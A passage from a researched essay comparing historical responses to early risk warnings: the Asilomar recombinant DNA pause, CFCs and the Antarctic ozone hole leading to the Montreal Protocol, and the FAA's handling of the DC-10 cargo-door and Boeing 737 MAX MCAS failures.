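The people who gave this warning were well placed to act on it, since Berg could call off his own experiment and the signatories of the 1974 letter were leaders of the field. Four of the eleven (Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness) had done the experiments that the letter cites as examples of the new technique. Berg thought the public trusted the scientists because they had drawn attention to risks in work they badly wanted to do.

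Berg and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, both noticed that scientists were much worse at seeing danger in their own experiments than in other people's. Pollack, who understood the experiment and raised the first alarm, said he was free to worry because his career did not depend on the technique, and that otherwise he would probably have found a reason not to. Mertz did have something to lose, and she gave up the project only after Pollack objected.

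The field was also small. Martin Rees, the British astronomer, suspects that this made a voluntary agreement easier to reach, and that fiercer competition and commercial pressure would make it harder today. A few companies took an interest early, among them the insulin maker Eli Lilly, which sent someone to Asilomar, but there was no industry yet with products to protect.

The NIH's role as the main funder explains compliance with the guidelines better than compliance with the 1974 pause. The NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could cut off laboratories that broke its rules. Companies were outside its reach but followed the rules too, and Berg thought this was because they feared that neighbours would picket their factories. Nobody enforced the pause. Everyone is said to have observed it, though Grace's evidence for this comes mainly from Berg. NIH funding may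 still have helped, because the agency's director promised prompt action on the committee's requests on the day Berg announced them, and researchers could guess that defiance might hurt their chances of another grant.

The scientists also had reason to fear public hostility and government regulation if they did nothing. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the public already knew the phrase "genetic engineering" and often disliked it. The film *The Andromeda Strain*, about a lethal microbe, had added to the anxiety. Many scientists at Asilomar wanted above all to keep the government from writing the rules. Boyer thought their effort to regulate themselves looked self-serving.

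The pause also required little sacrifice. It covered two types of experiment, and the conference that would review it took place seven months later. The rules that followed were more burdensome. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but soon turned against regulation, and he complained that for a couple of years he thought about regulations instead of science. Grace points out that a complete halt to the research would have been a far greater sacrifice, so the success of a short pause is weak evidence that the same scientists would have agreed to a long one.

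### Objections to Asilomar

Krimsky's main complaint was that scientists kept control of the question. Most participants came from fields that stood to benefit, few from the health sciences, and none represented environmental interests. He thought the organisers feared losing control of the issues if they opened the process further. One working group disagreed with the recommendations, and the organisers would not publish its view at length beside their own. Berg replied that journalists made up more than a tenth of those present and could report and criticise whatever they liked.

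Outsiders got a say afterwards. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, banned such research for three months, then extended the ban to six months. It also set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Congress considered bills to regulate the work but passed none, and Singer was among the researchers who testified against them.

The organisers also left out large subjects. Baltimore announced at the opening that the conference would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of people. Berg argued that these possibilities were still far off and that the participants had to deal with the experiments they were planning. That was a reasonable limit for a meeting of only a few days, but some of the possibilities were closer than he suggested. One of the working groups called for a treaty banning military use, and evidence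 that emerged after the fall of the Soviet Union showed that people had used recombinant techniques to engineer weapons. Krimsky criticised the neglect of commercial uses, and human trials of insulin from recombinant bacteria began in 1980. Marken argues in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the Asilomar approach equated containment with safety, which is little help with engineered crops that farmers plant in open fields.

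The hazard that the 1974 letter warned of did not appear, and Watson came to regard the whole exercise as a mistake. Berg conceded that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but he thought caution was sensible when they had no data. Most members of his committee privately believed that the experiments carried little or no risk, though none would say the risk was zero. Grace sees no inconsistency in their caution, because a small chance of a very large harm can justify a precaution that will probably turn out to be unnecessary.

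The reply shows only that a harmless outcome does not settle the matter. Hardly any experiment can be proved to carry no risk, so the size of the danger and what would be lost by stopping still matter. Davis had a good argument that the danger was tiny, but he made it after the letter appeared, and biologists did not yet know how often DNA moves between species in nature. That makes the seven-month pause easier to defend than the strict containment levels of 1976. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. Grace found no strong evidence either way, and MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced her study, cautions that nobody had independently checked the study's conclusions.

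The precautions did some good even though the feared hazard did not appear. Many biochemists who rushed into the field had never handled dangerous microbes. They sucked liquids into glass tubes by mouth and poured bacterial cultures down the sink, which horrified experienced microbiologists. Berg credits the guidelines with teaching them safer habits.

It is less clear that the rules would have worked if the hazard had been real. The geneticist George Church and his colleagues later found that the weakened *E. coli* could survive by feeding on the contents of burst ordinary *E. coli*, which are plentiful in sewers and intestines. Grace imagines a laboratory from which organisms escape about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. These precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but they would delay an outbreak that could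 destroy civilisation by only about a month.

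## CFCs: a predicted loss of ozone and the first controls

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that were used in refrigerators and as the propellant in spray cans. They don't burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing, whereas earlier refrigerants could poison people or catch fire. By 1968 annual sales of CFC spray cans had reached 2.3 billion, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. In 1974 two chemists calculated that these gases would destroy part of the ozone layer, which lies high in the atmosphere and absorbs the sun's most harmful ultraviolet light. Nobody had measured any loss, so the warning rested on theory, as did the letter on recombinant DNA that Paul Berg's committee published that summer. Berg could call off his own experiment, but the products the chemists were warning about belonged to other people.

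### How CFCs destroy ozone

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases went after use. The air already held roughly as much CFC as the world's factories had ever made, so nothing near the ground was removing it. Rain doesn't wash CFCs out, because they hardly dissolve in water, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere passes through them. The molecules therefore drift about for decades until some rise to between 20 and 40 kilometres, where short-wave ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. That atom reacts with ozone (O₃):

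Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

The chlorine monoxide (ClO) then meets a loose oxygen atom:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is now free to attack another ozone molecule. According to the magazine Resources, one chlorine molecule destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules in this way. The cycle pauses when chlorine takes hydrogen from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride. It starts again if hydroxyl (OH), a reactive fragment of water, breaks the hydrogen chloride apart. The total loss therefore depends on the speeds of many side reactions, and in 1974 chemists knew some of these speeds only roughly.

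Molina and Rowland's paper, in *Nature*, on 28 June 1974, gave no percentage for the loss. They calculated that, if production continued at the 1972 rate, CFCs would eventually release chlorine about as fast as nature supplied nitric oxide, which already helped to control the amount of ozone. The atmosphere could probably not absorb so much. (Later accounts attach numbers to the warning, but they disagree. *Resources* gives 7 to 13 per cent in fifteen years, and the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986) gives 20 to 30 per cent eventually.)

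Two other points in the paper turned out to matter. CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the air and take time to rise to the stratosphere, so any observed loss of ozone would probably keep growing for some time. The calculation covered only reactions between gases, because chemists knew essentially nothing about how chlorine behaved on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere.

### The ban on spray cans

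American officials at first put off a decision. In June 1975 a government task force chose to wait for a review by the National Academy of Sciences, according to the university chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*, from NJIT. That month Johnson Wax, a large maker of aerosols, said it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays. In July the Consumer Product Safety Commission turned down a request by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, for action on CFCs. The commission thought the evidence was insufficient.

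The Academy's report of September 1976 supported the theory. It estimated that if releases continued at the 1973 rate, they would eventually destroy between 2 and 20 per cent of the ozone, most likely about 7 per cent. Measurements could not yet confirm this, because past releases should have destroyed only about half of one per cent, while ozone varied naturally by up to 5 per cent either way. The Academy expected that some regulation would become necessary but advised that it could wait. It calculated that a two-year delay would add at most a sixth of one per cent to the later loss, and perhaps fewer than five deaths a year after more than a century.

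Within a month, federal agencies began announcing controls anyway. The FDA proposed a ban on CFCs in hair sprays and deodorants, the Environmental Protection Agency planned to phase out non-essential uses, and in November the safety commission granted the request it had refused the year before. By 1978 the United States had banned most uses of CFCs as propellants.

The Academy had shown that delay would do little harm, but restricting sprays would also cause little hardship. Toiletry sprays and similar non-essential products accounted for over half of worldwide releases, and home refrigerators for less than one per cent. The alternatives had faults, since hydrocarbon propellants were cheaper but highly flammable and pumps sprayed unevenly, but nobody needed an aerosol deodorant for their health. Customers had also begun to turn away from aerosols. World releases fell by about 15 per cent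 between 1974 and 1975, and all of that fall was in the United States.

Governments only partly accepted the warning. American rules did not restrict refrigerants, and most European countries and Japan preferred to wait. Foreign spray cans still contained CFCs in 1984.

### Falling estimates and the case for waiting

In 1977 Congress told federal agencies to report on the ozone layer every two years, and the Academy kept revising its figures. Jacobs (1980) reported in *New assessments of ozone depletion* that by early 1980 the Academy's estimate of ozone loss had more than doubled, to 16.5 per cent. A British government review published at almost the same time used essentially the same data but concluded that such estimates were of doubtful significance. One British objection, which the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980) summarises, was that a single global average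 made little sense because any loss would vary with latitude and season.

The estimates of ozone loss then fell to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in February 1984. Laboratories had remeasured several reactions that remove hydroxyl from the air and found them faster than chemists had assumed. That meant less hydroxyl to break up hydrogen chloride, and so less active chlorine. This was an ordinary scientific correction, but it made the American ban look hasty. *Ozone less endangered*, published in The Christian Science Monitor that March, concluded that the United States had acted "more out of fear than foresight".

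The producers had made a more careful argument in the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), a paper for a United Nations meeting in Copenhagen. Measurements disagreed with the models in several places. At 25 kilometres, for instance, instruments found much less chlorine monoxide than predicted. Three groups of statisticians, at Wisconsin, Princeton and the CFC maker DuPont, had studied ozone records for the 1970s and found slight increases, none clearly different from zero. They could detect a change as small as 1 or 2 per cent in a decade. The association called this "an early warning system" and argued that regulators could therefore wait until the theory was firm or somebody measured a significant decline.

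This plan was weak because the gases last so long in the air. As Molina and Rowland had pointed out, by the time a decline in ozone could be measured, the air would already hold enough CFCs to cause decades of further damage. The Academy had defended a two-year delay, but the association's delay had no end date. The statisticians were also looking for a change in the world total, so they could miss a severe loss in one region and season. According to the paper itself, the models predicted the greatest loss near the poles in winter.

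### The discovery over Antarctica

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It provided for research and information exchange, but the negotiators failed to agree on any controls. The ozone hole became public two months later. Some short accounts reverse the order. *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987), a commentary on a review by Rowland and Molina, puts the convention in October 1985, while the chronology from NJIT has the order right.

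The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since 1956. Observers wrote their readings on paper, and a large backlog had built up by the time Jonathan Shanklin, a young physicist, joined in 1977. In UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, he recalls preparing an open-day display that he expected to show the public that ozone had not changed and they could keep their spray cans, but the spring values had dropped. By 1984 the layer over Halley in spring was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades.

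Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported the loss in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985) and suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere uniquely sensitive to chlorine. They also criticised the reassuring models, which described the air at 30 degrees north but which people had accepted by default as global. The British objection of 1980 was right that the loss would vary with place and season, but the variation made the danger worse.

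### What happened to the satellite readings

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had carried two ozone instruments since 1978. Its software flagged doubtful readings, including any below 180 Dobson units, but never deleted them. (A hundred Dobson units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.) A popular story holds that the software threw away the low Antarctic readings as errors. Richard McPeters, who headed the team that processed the data, denied this in a letter that appears in the IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). He traced the story to a colleague who had not been working on the data and gave a wrong answer in a television interview.

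To turn ultraviolet measurements into an ozone total, the software compared them with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which ran from 200 to 650 units. It flagged readings far outside that range because it could not process them reliably. Slow computers had also left the team about nine months behind. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that the team processed the readings for October 1983 in June 1984 and noticed the burst of flags within hours.

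The satellite team ruled out a fault in the instrument and compared its figures with those from the American station at the South Pole, which showed a normal ozone level of about 300 Dobson units, roughly twice the satellite's values. The station's figures were wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths. The Halley figures would have shown that the satellite was right, but the British did not send them to the international archive in Canada. New data from the South Pole confirmed the satellite's readings in October 1984. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August, and Farman's paper came out in the months between.

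McPeters and Pawan Bhartia were defending their own team, and Farman remembered events differently. In an oral history quoted in a reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's blog post *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), Farman says that the software was flagging about 70 per cent of the October data and nobody was looking. But he agrees that NASA did not delete the readings, and he thinks its scientists learned of the British results in about January 1985, after the date of the Prague summary. NASA's account is better supported, because Schmidt obtained a copy of that summary.

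Scientists missed other chances to compare measurements. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia to ask whether satellites could confirm his low values. The centre did not manage the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone there forwarded the question to Bhartia's group in Maryland, which had not yet processed that month's data. Shigeru Chubachi had measured unusually low ozone at Japan's Syowa station in 1982 and presented the result at a conference in Greece in 1984. According to Martin Heimann, another commenter on Schmidt's post, people at the conference told Chubachi to check his instrument.

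NASA noticed and recorded the satellite's signal but did not judge it correctly for some months, because the only independent check was faulty. The flag itself did little harm. Farman's team and Chubachi had the measurements that NASA needed, but the archive that should have connected them with NASA did not hold the Halley data.

### From the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol

NASA's map, which the *New York Times* printed in November 1985, showed that the loss covered the whole continent, but not what caused it. Some scientists thought that rising air poor in ozone might explain the hole, and others suspected the solar cycle. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that chlorine became active on the surfaces of polar clouds. An aircraft expedition in 1987 provided the definitive evidence for chlorine's role. Molina and Rowland had correctly warned in 1974 that CFCs threatened the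 ozone layer, but they had been unable to include the kind of reaction that did the worst damage.

On 16 September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which froze the production and use of the main CFCs and then required cuts. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out, complete worldwide by 2010. Damage had therefore been measured before the first binding global controls, but sources disagree about how much the discovery of the ozone hole led to them. UKRI, the British research funder, says that the discovery "led directly" to the protocol, and cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that without Farman's team the treaty would have come five to ten years later. Bhartia and McPeters note that plans to phase out CFCs were under way before the discovery. They think the discovery arguably had no direct influence on the signing, though it greatly helped the public and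 policymakers to accept the controls.

Deloitte's figure looks too high, because NASA already had its own result ready for Prague, and without the British paper the world would probably have learned of the hole within months. The hole itself is harder to dismiss as a cause of the agreement on limits. In March 1985, when the best estimates of eventual ozone loss were 2 to 4 per cent, negotiators could not agree on any limits. Thirty months later they did. The timing does not prove that the hole led to the agreement, but the new evidence is a better explanation than any change in the theory, because the cause of the hole was still under investigation for most of that time.

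The availability of substitutes explains much of the order in which controls came. Governments could ban CFC propellants cheaply in the 1970s, but CFC refrigerants had no equally easy replacement. Shanklin's statement that alternatives were already available by the time of the 1987 Montreal Protocol is only partly true, because fifteen CFC producers were still jointly studying the safety of replacements in 1989.

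It also helped that a few large chemical companies made most of the CFCs. Governments had few firms to persuade, and DuPont, the largest, could hope to sell the replacements. DuPont announced its support for international limits in 1986. But it had been just as dominant in 1981, when its own statisticians supplied part of the case for waiting. Its size can explain why agreement was quick once it changed its mind, but not why it changed its mind after the ozone hole had appeared.

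## Two airliners kept flying after a warning: the DC-10 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The regulator that approves an airliner's design can later ground every aircraft of that type, whereas no single authority could take CFCs off the world market in 1974. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has twice held back from grounding a type after an accident had shown how it could fail. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 over Canada. Nobody died, but in March 1974 the same fault destroyed a DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after software had repeatedly forced its nose down, and another crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later. The two MAX crashes also killed 346 people in total.

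### How the FAA approves an aircraft and what it can do afterwards

A manufacturer with a new airliner applies for a type certificate, which is the FAA's finding that the design meets its safety rules. The company tests parts, flies prototypes and analyses what would happen if each system failed. The FAA checks only some of this work itself and lets engineers employed by the manufacturer approve much of the rest on its behalf.

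Under modern rules, engineers classify each possible failure by its effect. A "major" failure makes flying noticeably harder, and a "catastrophic" one would probably destroy the aircraft. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely, about once in a billion flight hours, that nobody should expect one in the life of the whole fleet, and no single fault should be able to cause it. The rules for a major failure are much looser. The classification often depends on what the engineers assume the pilots will do, so a weak design can meet the rules if those assumptions are too optimistic.

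Once the type is in service, the mildest remedy is a service bulletin, in which the manufacturer recommends an inspection or a modification. Airlines usually follow the important ones but may choose not to. An airworthiness directive is legally binding. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, and airlines may not fly an aircraft that has not complied by the deadline. The public normally gets to comment first, but in an emergency the FAA can put a directive into force at once. A directive may require new parts or only change what pilots must do. The most drastic step is to ground the type. Other countries' regulators have usually followed the authority that first certified an aircraft, so the FAA's choice also affects airlines outside the United States.

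### The cargo door that opened over Windsor

Many aircraft doors are larger than their frames, so cabin pressure holds them shut. The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards, and only its latches held it shut against the pressure. An electric motor drove four latches into place, and a ground worker then closed a handle on the outside. The handle slid a lockpin behind each latch, shut a small vent door and turned off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches were not fully closed, the pins would not fit and the handle was supposed to jam.

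On 12 June 1972, a ramp worker in Detroit could not close this handle on an American Airlines DC-10, so he forced it with his knee. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American accidents but can only recommend changes. According to its *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor* (1973), forcing the handle left the vent door slightly crooked. The worker pointed out the crooked door to a mechanic, who released the aircraft anyway. The warning light in the cockpit was not lit.

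The door blew off at 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario. The cargo hold lost its pressure instantly while the cabin above was still pressurized, and the difference broke the floor between them. The cables from the cockpit to the tail and the rear engine ran through the floor beams, so the collapse cut some of them and jammed others. The captain lost the rudder, control of one engine and most of his ability to raise or lower the nose. He landed fast at Detroit, and the first officer kept the aircraft near the runway by reversing the engines unevenly. All 67 people on board survived, eleven with minor injuries.

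The manufacturer's tests showed that a push of about 120 pounds could close the handle without the pins in place, because parts of the linkage bent. The same bending could press the switch that turned off the warning light. By luck, nobody was sitting on the section of floor that collapsed. In a ground test in 1970, another DC-10 cargo door had already blown open and the floor had collapsed.

### A telephone call in place of an order

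The NTSB sent the FAA two recommendations on 6 July 1972, less than four weeks after the accident. It asked for a lock that made it impossible to close the handle unless the pins were in place, and for vents between the cabin and the rear hold, so that losing a door would not make the floor collapse. Either change would probably have kept the floor from collapsing at Windsor, and the vents would have helped whatever had caused the door to open.

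John Shaffer, the head of the FAA, replied the next day that airlines were checking the doors every 100 flight hours and would make the modifications in two service bulletins within 300 hours. He promised to consider further changes but warned that complete venting might not be feasible. He did not mention a directive. One of the bulletins, which called for thicker wiring to the latch motor, dated from before the accident. Three airlines had reported that the motors sometimes failed to close the latches, and McDonnell Douglas had described this as a cause of flight delays. American Airlines had not yet fitted the new wiring and was not required to.

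Shaffer had settled the matter three weeks earlier. The journalists Paul Eddy, Elaine Potter and Bruce Page later reconstructed the episode from documents that emerged after the Paris crash. The FAA's regional office in Los Angeles had started to draft a directive. On 16 June Shaffer telephoned Jackson McGowen, the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division, and the two agreed that the company would correct the door through service bulletins, a deal critics later called the "gentlemen's agreement". The regional office dropped its draft. A directive would have made it public that the aircraft was unsafe while Douglas was competing for orders with Lockheed's similar TriStar.

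Dan Applegate was in charge of product engineering at Convair, the subcontractor that built the DC-10's fuselage. On 27 June he wrote to his superiors that design changes had made the door's latching system less safe, and that the 1970 test had already shown that the floor could collapse. He thought DC-10 cargo doors were bound to come open over the next twenty years, and he expected this would usually destroy the aircraft. He urged Convair to press Douglas at the highest level to change the floor.

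Applegate's manager did not dispute the facts, but pointed out that Convair might have to pay for the repair if it raised the subject. Senior managers decided not to approach Douglas, so Applegate's memo never reached anyone who could change the aircraft. The memo is the most quoted document in the case, but it probably matters less than it seems, because the NTSB had publicly told the FAA almost the same thing, leaving out only Applegate's forecast of another accident.

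### The Paris crash

Douglas's later bulletins added a metal plate to stiffen the linkage, a small window through which ground staff could see a lockpin, and a notice about closing the door. On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Orly airport in Paris for London without the plate. Workers had never fitted it, although Douglas's factory records showed that they had done so in 1972, before delivery. The linkage was also out of adjustment, so the ground worker at Orly could close the handle without unusual force. Apparently nobody looked through the window.

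The door came off at about 11,000 feet. SKYbrary's *DC10, en-route, Paris France, 1974*, an extract from the official report, describes the same sequence as at Windsor, in which the cabin lost pressure, the floor broke and the controls were damaged. The aircraft hit the ground 77 seconds later in the forest of Ermenonville, and Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10 TC-JAV, Sunday 3 March 1974* records that all 346 people on board died. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, attributes the different outcome to the load on the floor, which was light at Windsor and heavy over Ermenonville. A nearly full cabin is normal for an airliner, so the survival of everyone at Windsor was poor evidence that the fault was survivable.

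The French investigators concluded that the dangers had been evident since Windsor and that no effective correction had followed (Accidents Investigation Branch, *Conclusions TC-JAV*, 2008, an online copy of the British translation). They criticised the inadequate vents and the routing of all the control cables beneath the floor, so the flight controls lacked the redundancy they appeared to have.

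A binding order in 1972 might not have saved the Turkish aircraft. If the FAA had made Douglas's bulletins compulsory, the false factory records would still have shown that the work was complete, though an inspection might have caught the error. An order based on the NTSB's recommendations would have done more, because the vents would have protected the floor even if the work on the door was done wrong. The worst effect of the informal agreement was therefore that it let Douglas choose the remedy. After the Paris crash the FAA made changes to the door compulsory, and in 1975 it ordered stronger floors or better vents on wide-body airliners generally.

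### MCAS and what Boeing told the FAA

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous version to be able to fly it without simulator training, which would save airlines money. But the MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, and in some steep manoeuvres the nose tended to rise too easily. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

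MCAS relied on a single sensor on the side of the fuselage to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, the software would push the nose down during a normal climb. Each push lasted up to ten seconds. Pilots could reverse it with a switch on the control column, but another push could start five seconds after they released it. To end the cycle, the crew had to turn off the electric power to the tail with two cutout switches.

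Most of what is public about the certification comes from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's staff collected about 600,000 pages of records for it. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its harshest judgements therefore come from one party, but it draws largely on Boeing's and the FAA's own documents.

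Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within four seconds. Under that assumption, a false activation was not a catastrophic failure, so the design could depend on one sensor. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but could find no record of having told the FAA.

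Boeing employees raised other doubts in June 2016. One who acted for the FAA in certification work asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly told him that MCAS would shut down at once. Another engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety problem. A colleague thought they were not, except that a pilot fighting the software might gradually end up with the tail badly out of position, which is close to what later happened over the Java Sea.

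Boeing also made MCAS several times more powerful during flight testing in 2016, but its table of hazards for the FAA still gave the old limits. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training believed that the software worked only far outside normal flight. In March 2016, they approved Boeing's request to remove it from the pilots' manual. When the FAA certified the aircraft a year later, most of its future pilots had no way of knowing that MCAS existed.

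Boeing replied that the FAA had considered the final version of MCAS and found that it met the rules. Some parts of the agency knew more than others, since FAA pilots took part in test flights. But in January 2021, in a settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about the system. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022.

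### The Lion Air crash and the emergency directive

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the crew tried the cutout switches and flew on without electric trim. This close call showed both the fault and the remedy, but the captain's entry in the maintenance log left out the use of the switches and the continuous stall warning, and the airline sent the same aircraft out the next morning. The new crew fought more than twenty activations before the aircraft hit the sea thirteen minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

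Boeing sent pilots a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive the next day. The agency warned that a single faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and "possible impact with terrain". It told crews to use the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, which includes turning off the cutout switches.

Neither document contained the name MCAS. An FAA manager had removed it from the draft directive, and the FAA had not required any training. Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, defended the removal on the ground that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency, when they needed to recognise a runaway stabiliser and not diagnose its cause. But Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who specialises in how people operate machines, told the committee that the signs of a faulty sensor differed from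 those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so pilots who did not know about MCAS would take longer to identify the problem.

Boeing described MCAS to the airlines on 10 November, after many had asked. Pilots were furious, and some complained through NASA's confidential reporting system. At a meeting with the American Airlines pilots' union on 27 November, a Boeing official said MCAS did not depend on one sensor alone, because "the function and the trained pilot" together made up the system. He expected a software fix in about six weeks.

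### The forecast of fifteen crashes

On 3 December FAA staff estimated the danger to the fleet with the agency's standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. Put simply, they multiplied the number of times a fault was likely to occur by the chance that it would cause a crash. A review board in Seattle considered the form on 11 December, and it is printed in the record of a later U.S. House of Representatives hearing.

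The staff expected the fleet to reach 4,800 aircraft and to fly for 30 years. They assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation, even with the emergency directive in force. They estimated that, if nobody fixed the software, there would be slightly more than 15 fatal crashes, an average of one every two years. These would kill over 2,900 people, including five on the ground for every 100 on board.

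These figures also show roughly how often the staff must have expected the fault to occur:

15 crashes = 1,500 false activations × 0.01

Over 30 years, 4,800 aircraft would fly for 144,000 aircraft-years, so 1,500 activations are about one for every 96 aircraft-years.

The FAA expected Boeing's fix by July 2019. If some 350 aircraft flew for the seven months until then, they would accumulate about 200 aircraft-years and have about two false activations. If one crew in 100 failed, the chance of a crash before the fix would be about 2 per cent. The chance would be higher if the 4,800 aircraft joined the fleet gradually, because the same number of activations would fall in fewer aircraft-years. This estimate is the strongest argument for letting the MAX fly, because nearly all of the fifteen projected crashes fell after the software would have been changed. The figure of fifteen therefore exaggerated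 the danger of waiting for the fix.

The case depends almost entirely on the figure of one crew in 100:

| Crews who fail to respond | Crashes over the fleet's life | Crashes expected before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 1 |

The FAA had little evidence for the top row. By December 2018 two crews were known to have faced a false activation in service, and one had crashed. If only one crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least one crash in two attempts would have been 1 − 0.99², or about 2 per cent. That comparison is a little unfair, because neither Lion Air crew had the directive to help them. But according to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the agency assumed that 99 crews in 100 could follow the directive and react within ten seconds, and Boeing's test pilot had taken longer than that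 in a simulator. Michael Gillen concluded in a 2016 dissertation at the University of North Dakota that startled pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities. If the staff had assumed that one crew in ten would fail, they would have calculated about a one in five chance of a crash before July.

The FAA declined to tell the committee which senior officials knew of the forecast. Ali Bahrami, the agency's top safety official, said he was not familiar with the details. On 14 February 2019 he briefed the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, and a colleague, and the FAA described the Lion Air crash to them as a "one-off".

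### The Ethiopian Airlines crash

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. In January 2019 it told the FAA that MCAS did not affect the knowledge or skills pilots needed, and it proposed reading-only training. The FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal in simulators on 13 March.

On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor had again given a false reading soon after take-off. The crew used the cutout switches to turn off the electric power that moves the tail, as the directive required. But by then the tail was so far out of position, and the aircraft was flying so fast, that the pilots could not turn the hand wheel that moves the tail manually. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American investigators later argued that the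 crew should have reduced engine power and corrected the tail's position before using the switches. That may be right, but then the directive worked only if pilots took several steps in a sensible order within seconds, while alarms were sounding.

China grounded the MAX the next day and the European Union the day after. The FAA waited for satellite data showing that the two flights had followed similar paths. The Flight Safety Foundation records that the FAA grounded the MAX 8 and MAX 9 on 13 March, the day set for the simulator tests. The MAX stayed out of American service until late 2020. By then MCAS compared readings from two sensors and could push the nose down only once per event, and pilots had to train in a simulator.

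### How each warning lost its force

After Windsor, the FAA and Douglas treated a fault in the door mainly as a problem of how people handled it. They had some reason to, because the ramp worker had used his knee to close the door, and the NTSB's statement of probable cause began with the improper engagement of the latches during preparation for flight. But the NTSB also blamed a design that let the door look closed when it wasn't. The extra checks, the window and the notice all relied on a ground worker to spot an unlatched door, which the mechanism should have prevented. The plate did improve the design, but Douglas's factory failed to fit it.

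The FAA's mistake in 2018 was slightly different. By the time it issued the directive, it had accepted that the design of MCAS was dangerous and decided that Boeing would have to change it, but it underestimated the risk of flying the plane until the new software was ready. During those months the only protection was a checklist, which made pilots responsible for a fault that they had not known was possible. Boeing had chosen to use a single sensor because it was confident that pilots could handle such a fault, so the directive in effect relied on an assumption that had just proved wrong.

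In both cases an earlier crew had survived, which was reassuring but misleading, because each crew had an advantage that an average crew could not count on. The Windsor captain had used a simulator to practise steering a DC-10 with its engines, and the Lion Air crew on 28 October had a third pilot to help.

### The defences

The FAA and Boeing maintained that the MAX's certification had followed the rules. In December 2018 Boeing showed the FAA a list of what its analyses had left out, including the effects of false data from one sensor, and concluded that none of these omissions broke a regulation. The FAA reached the same conclusion in its own review early in 2019. DeFazio's committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, since two aircraft that complied with them had crashed.

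Bahrami argued that pilots are part of every aircraft's safety design, and that regulators rely on them in many other emergencies. Crews do routinely handle engine failures that would otherwise be fatal, but they practise these repeatedly in simulators, whereas no pilot had practised a false activation of MCAS.

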